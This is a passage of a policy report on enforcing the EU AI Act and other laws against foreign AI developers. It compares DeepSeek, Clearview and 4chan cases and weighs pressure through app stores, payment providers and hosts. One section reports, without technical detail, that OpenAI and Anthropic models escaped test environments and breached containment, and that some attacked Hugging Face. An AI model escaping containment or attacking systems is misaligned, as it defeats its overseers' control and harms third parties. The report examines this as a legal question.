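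The Commission did not name the recipients at first, and said it had left out some providers with which it was already in close contact. In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, named OpenAI and Anthropic. She said that several Chinese companies, which she did not name, had also received binding requests, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026).

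The Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models escaped from tests, after finding the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient. Its notice of 25 November, *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, records that it asked for every case in which a model breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed since. Both companies have offices in the EU, so the Chinese recipients are the better test of what happens when a developer has none. The Commission has not published their answers or announced any fine.

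The staff for this work is small. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people days before the powers began, roughly one for each company in the first round. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, gives a slightly higher count, with more than 40 of the office's more than 140 staff in the AI safety unit. A panel of 60 outside experts also advises the office and can alert it to systemic risks.

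National authorities, which will handle most high-risk systems such as the hiring tool, are further behind. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that by March 2026 only eight member states had notified the Commission of the single contact point the Act requires, although the deadline was August 2025.

### Whether the Act covers an escaped model

Lawyers dispute the Commission's power to investigate the escapes at all, according to *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026). Barry Scannell, a partner at William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He also thought it a stretch to say that an agent enters service by escaping from its test environment.

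Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports that an unnamed Commission official said the Commission will not police testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compared this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

The official's version is hard to find in the Act. Article 2 covers providers that place a model on the market, while a test based on the model's effect on the market would be closer to South Korea's rule. The Commission has better arguments. OpenAI and Anthropic already supply other models in the EU, so they are providers and the Commission can send them questions. The testing exemption also covers only work done before a model reaches the market. Stan reports that the models that attacked Hugging Face included OpenAI's flagship, Sol. If Sol was already on sale in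 the EU, the exemption does not cover later tests of it. Scannell's objection is strongest for a research model that OpenAI had pre-trained separately and never released.

### Companies that refused

Data-protection and online-safety regulators have more experience with companies that deny being covered.

In late January 2025 the Italian data-protection authority asked the two Chinese companies behind the DeepSeek chatbot what personal data they collected and where they stored it. The companies replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January the authority ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data and opened an investigation. The app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores, although people could reportedly still use the website. Italy's competition authority had more success in a separate consumer case over warnings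 about false answers, which it closed after DeepSeek offered commitments.

In May 2025, the Berlin data-protection commissioner asked DeepSeek either to stop unlawfully transferring user data to China or to remove its apps from the German app stores. DeepSeek did neither, so in June she reported the apps to Apple and Google as illegal content, using the notice procedure in the Digital Services Act. She argued that EU law applied because the apps had German descriptions and the chatbot could answer in German. Apple and Google must examine such a notice promptly, but they decide whether to remove the apps.

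Clearview AI collected billions of photographs from the web to build a face-search service for police, and European regulators relied on the GDPR's monitoring rule to act against it. Clearview answered that it had no office or customers in Europe. The Italian, Greek and French authorities each fined it €20 million in 2022. France later added €5.2 million because Clearview had not complied, and the Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million in 2024. The campaign group noyb, which says that Clearview has ignored the fines, filed a criminal complaint in Austria against the company and its managers in October 2025. A criminal case is harder to ignore than a fine because managers can be arrested if they travel to Europe.

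In the UK, the Information Commissioner fined Clearview about £7.5 million in 2022. A tribunal overturned the fine because Clearview's customers were foreign police and security agencies, whose activities it held to be outside the scope of UK data protection law. In October 2025 the Upper Tribunal reversed that decision and ruled that the regulator had jurisdiction. It held that the exclusion protects foreign states but not a private company that sells to them, and that the law can cover a company even when its customers do the monitoring. It sent the case back to the lower tribunal, and more than three years after issuing the fine, the regulator had not collected any of it.

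Ofcom asked 4chan, an American message board, for its revenue and its assessment of illegal content. 4chan supplied neither. Its lawyers argued that a US company with no presence in Britain had no obligations to Ofcom and that the US Constitution protected its speech. Ofcom considered the site subject to UK law because it had UK users, and in October 2025 fined it £20,000 plus £100 a day. 4chan, which had already sued Ofcom in a federal court in Washington, refused to pay.

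The regulators in these cases struggled because the companies had nothing they could reach. None lost because its rule did not apply, though the Information Commissioner came close to losing that way. DeepSeek made concessions where it depended on app stores and wanted users. Clearview's customers were elsewhere, and 4chan had little to lose from a British fine.

### Pressure through other companies

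A regulator that cannot reach a developer can try to act through the companies the developer depends on. The table gives a rough judgement of how well this would work with each company if it cooperated.

| Point of pressure | API sold to businesses | Service sold to consumers | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment providers | Good for accounts billed by card, weaker for invoices | Good for subscriptions, none for free use | None |
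| Cloud hosts | Good, unless the developer owns its servers | Good, unless the developer owns its servers | Can remove hosted copies, not downloaded ones |
| App stores | None | Good for the app, none for the website | None |
| Business customers | Strong | None | Good for companies that host or build on the model |
| Network blocking | Weak | Moderate, because users can turn to VPNs | Weak |

A regulator can best reach an API developer through its business customers, which have offices, staff and money in the territory. Sweden's data-protection authority fined the country's police in 2021 for using Clearview, though it would have struggled to collect a fine from Clearview itself. In the hiring case, the French data-protection authority could order the employer to stop sending applicants' CVs to the tool, however the AI Act applies to the model behind it. The employer would stop paying the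 Singapore company, which would then have a reason to press the Canadian developer or switch models.

Network blocking is also weak against the same chain. French internet providers could block the developer's address, but the API calls go from Singapore to Virginia without passing through their networks. Blocking the hiring tool's website would work only until the company moved it to a new address. Blocking works better against consumer chatbots, and China mainly uses it that way. It is least effective against published weights, because anyone can repost the file elsewhere.

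Cloud hosts and payment companies could cut a developer off quickly, and the large ones have European business to protect, but a regulator needs a legal basis for asking. Ofcom can ask a court to order payment and advertising companies to stop serving a site, or internet providers and app stores to block it. The Commission's powers over general-purpose models apply only to the provider. For AI systems, national authorities can require online intermediaries to restrict access to a website, but only when the risk is serious and nothing else works. The hiring tool could face that kind of order, but the model on its own could not.

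Weights in a public repository may be an exception. Because a repository is a hosting service, an authority could copy Berlin's approach and report the weights to its operator as illegal content. The operator would then have to decide whether a missing training summary makes a file illegal, and might reasonably doubt that it does.

### Whether unenforced claims weaken the law

The law professor Dan Svantesson distinguishes a state's "bark" jurisdiction, the claims it makes, from its "bite" jurisdiction, the claims it can enforce. Critics of broad claims argue that making too many claims a state cannot enforce damages the law. They say that companies that comply pay for documentation and representatives while competitors that ignore the rules pay nothing. Other companies also learn from each unpaid fine that refusing costs little, and people in the territory think they have protection when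 they do not.

The usual argument is that enforcement against a few holdouts matters less than the behaviour of large suppliers, which comply to keep access to the market. Anu Bradford, who named this the "Brussels effect", argues that companies often extend EU standards worldwide because one product is cheaper than several. In 2023, for example, Italy's data-protection authority acted against ChatGPT, although it could not have shut the service down in San Francisco. OpenAI, which then had no EU establishment, blocked Italian users itself and restored the service about four weeks later with new privacy notices and controls.

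The prospect of losing a market gives OpenAI a reason to comply but is largely irrelevant to Clearview. A supplier complies to keep a market only if it earns something there, and the less it earns, the less it loses by refusing. An API developer with two hundred French accounts has revenue at stake, but perhaps less than the cost of evaluating a model and appointing a representative. It may leave, which at least ends the supply. A laboratory that publishes weights for free earns nothing from European downloads, and its model will stay in use across Europe even if it ignores the regulator. Its only commercial reason to comply is any paid service it sells alongside the weights.

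A legal claim that a regulator cannot enforce against a developer can still be useful if it supports action against someone the regulator can reach. The Berlin commissioner could report DeepSeek's apps to the app stores as illegal only because the GDPR applied to a company in China. The critics' argument is much stronger where a claim binds a distant company and the authority has no one else to act against. The AI Act's model rules come close to this when a developer publishes weights from abroad. Requiring European hosts to check for a training summary would give the Commission someone to fine.
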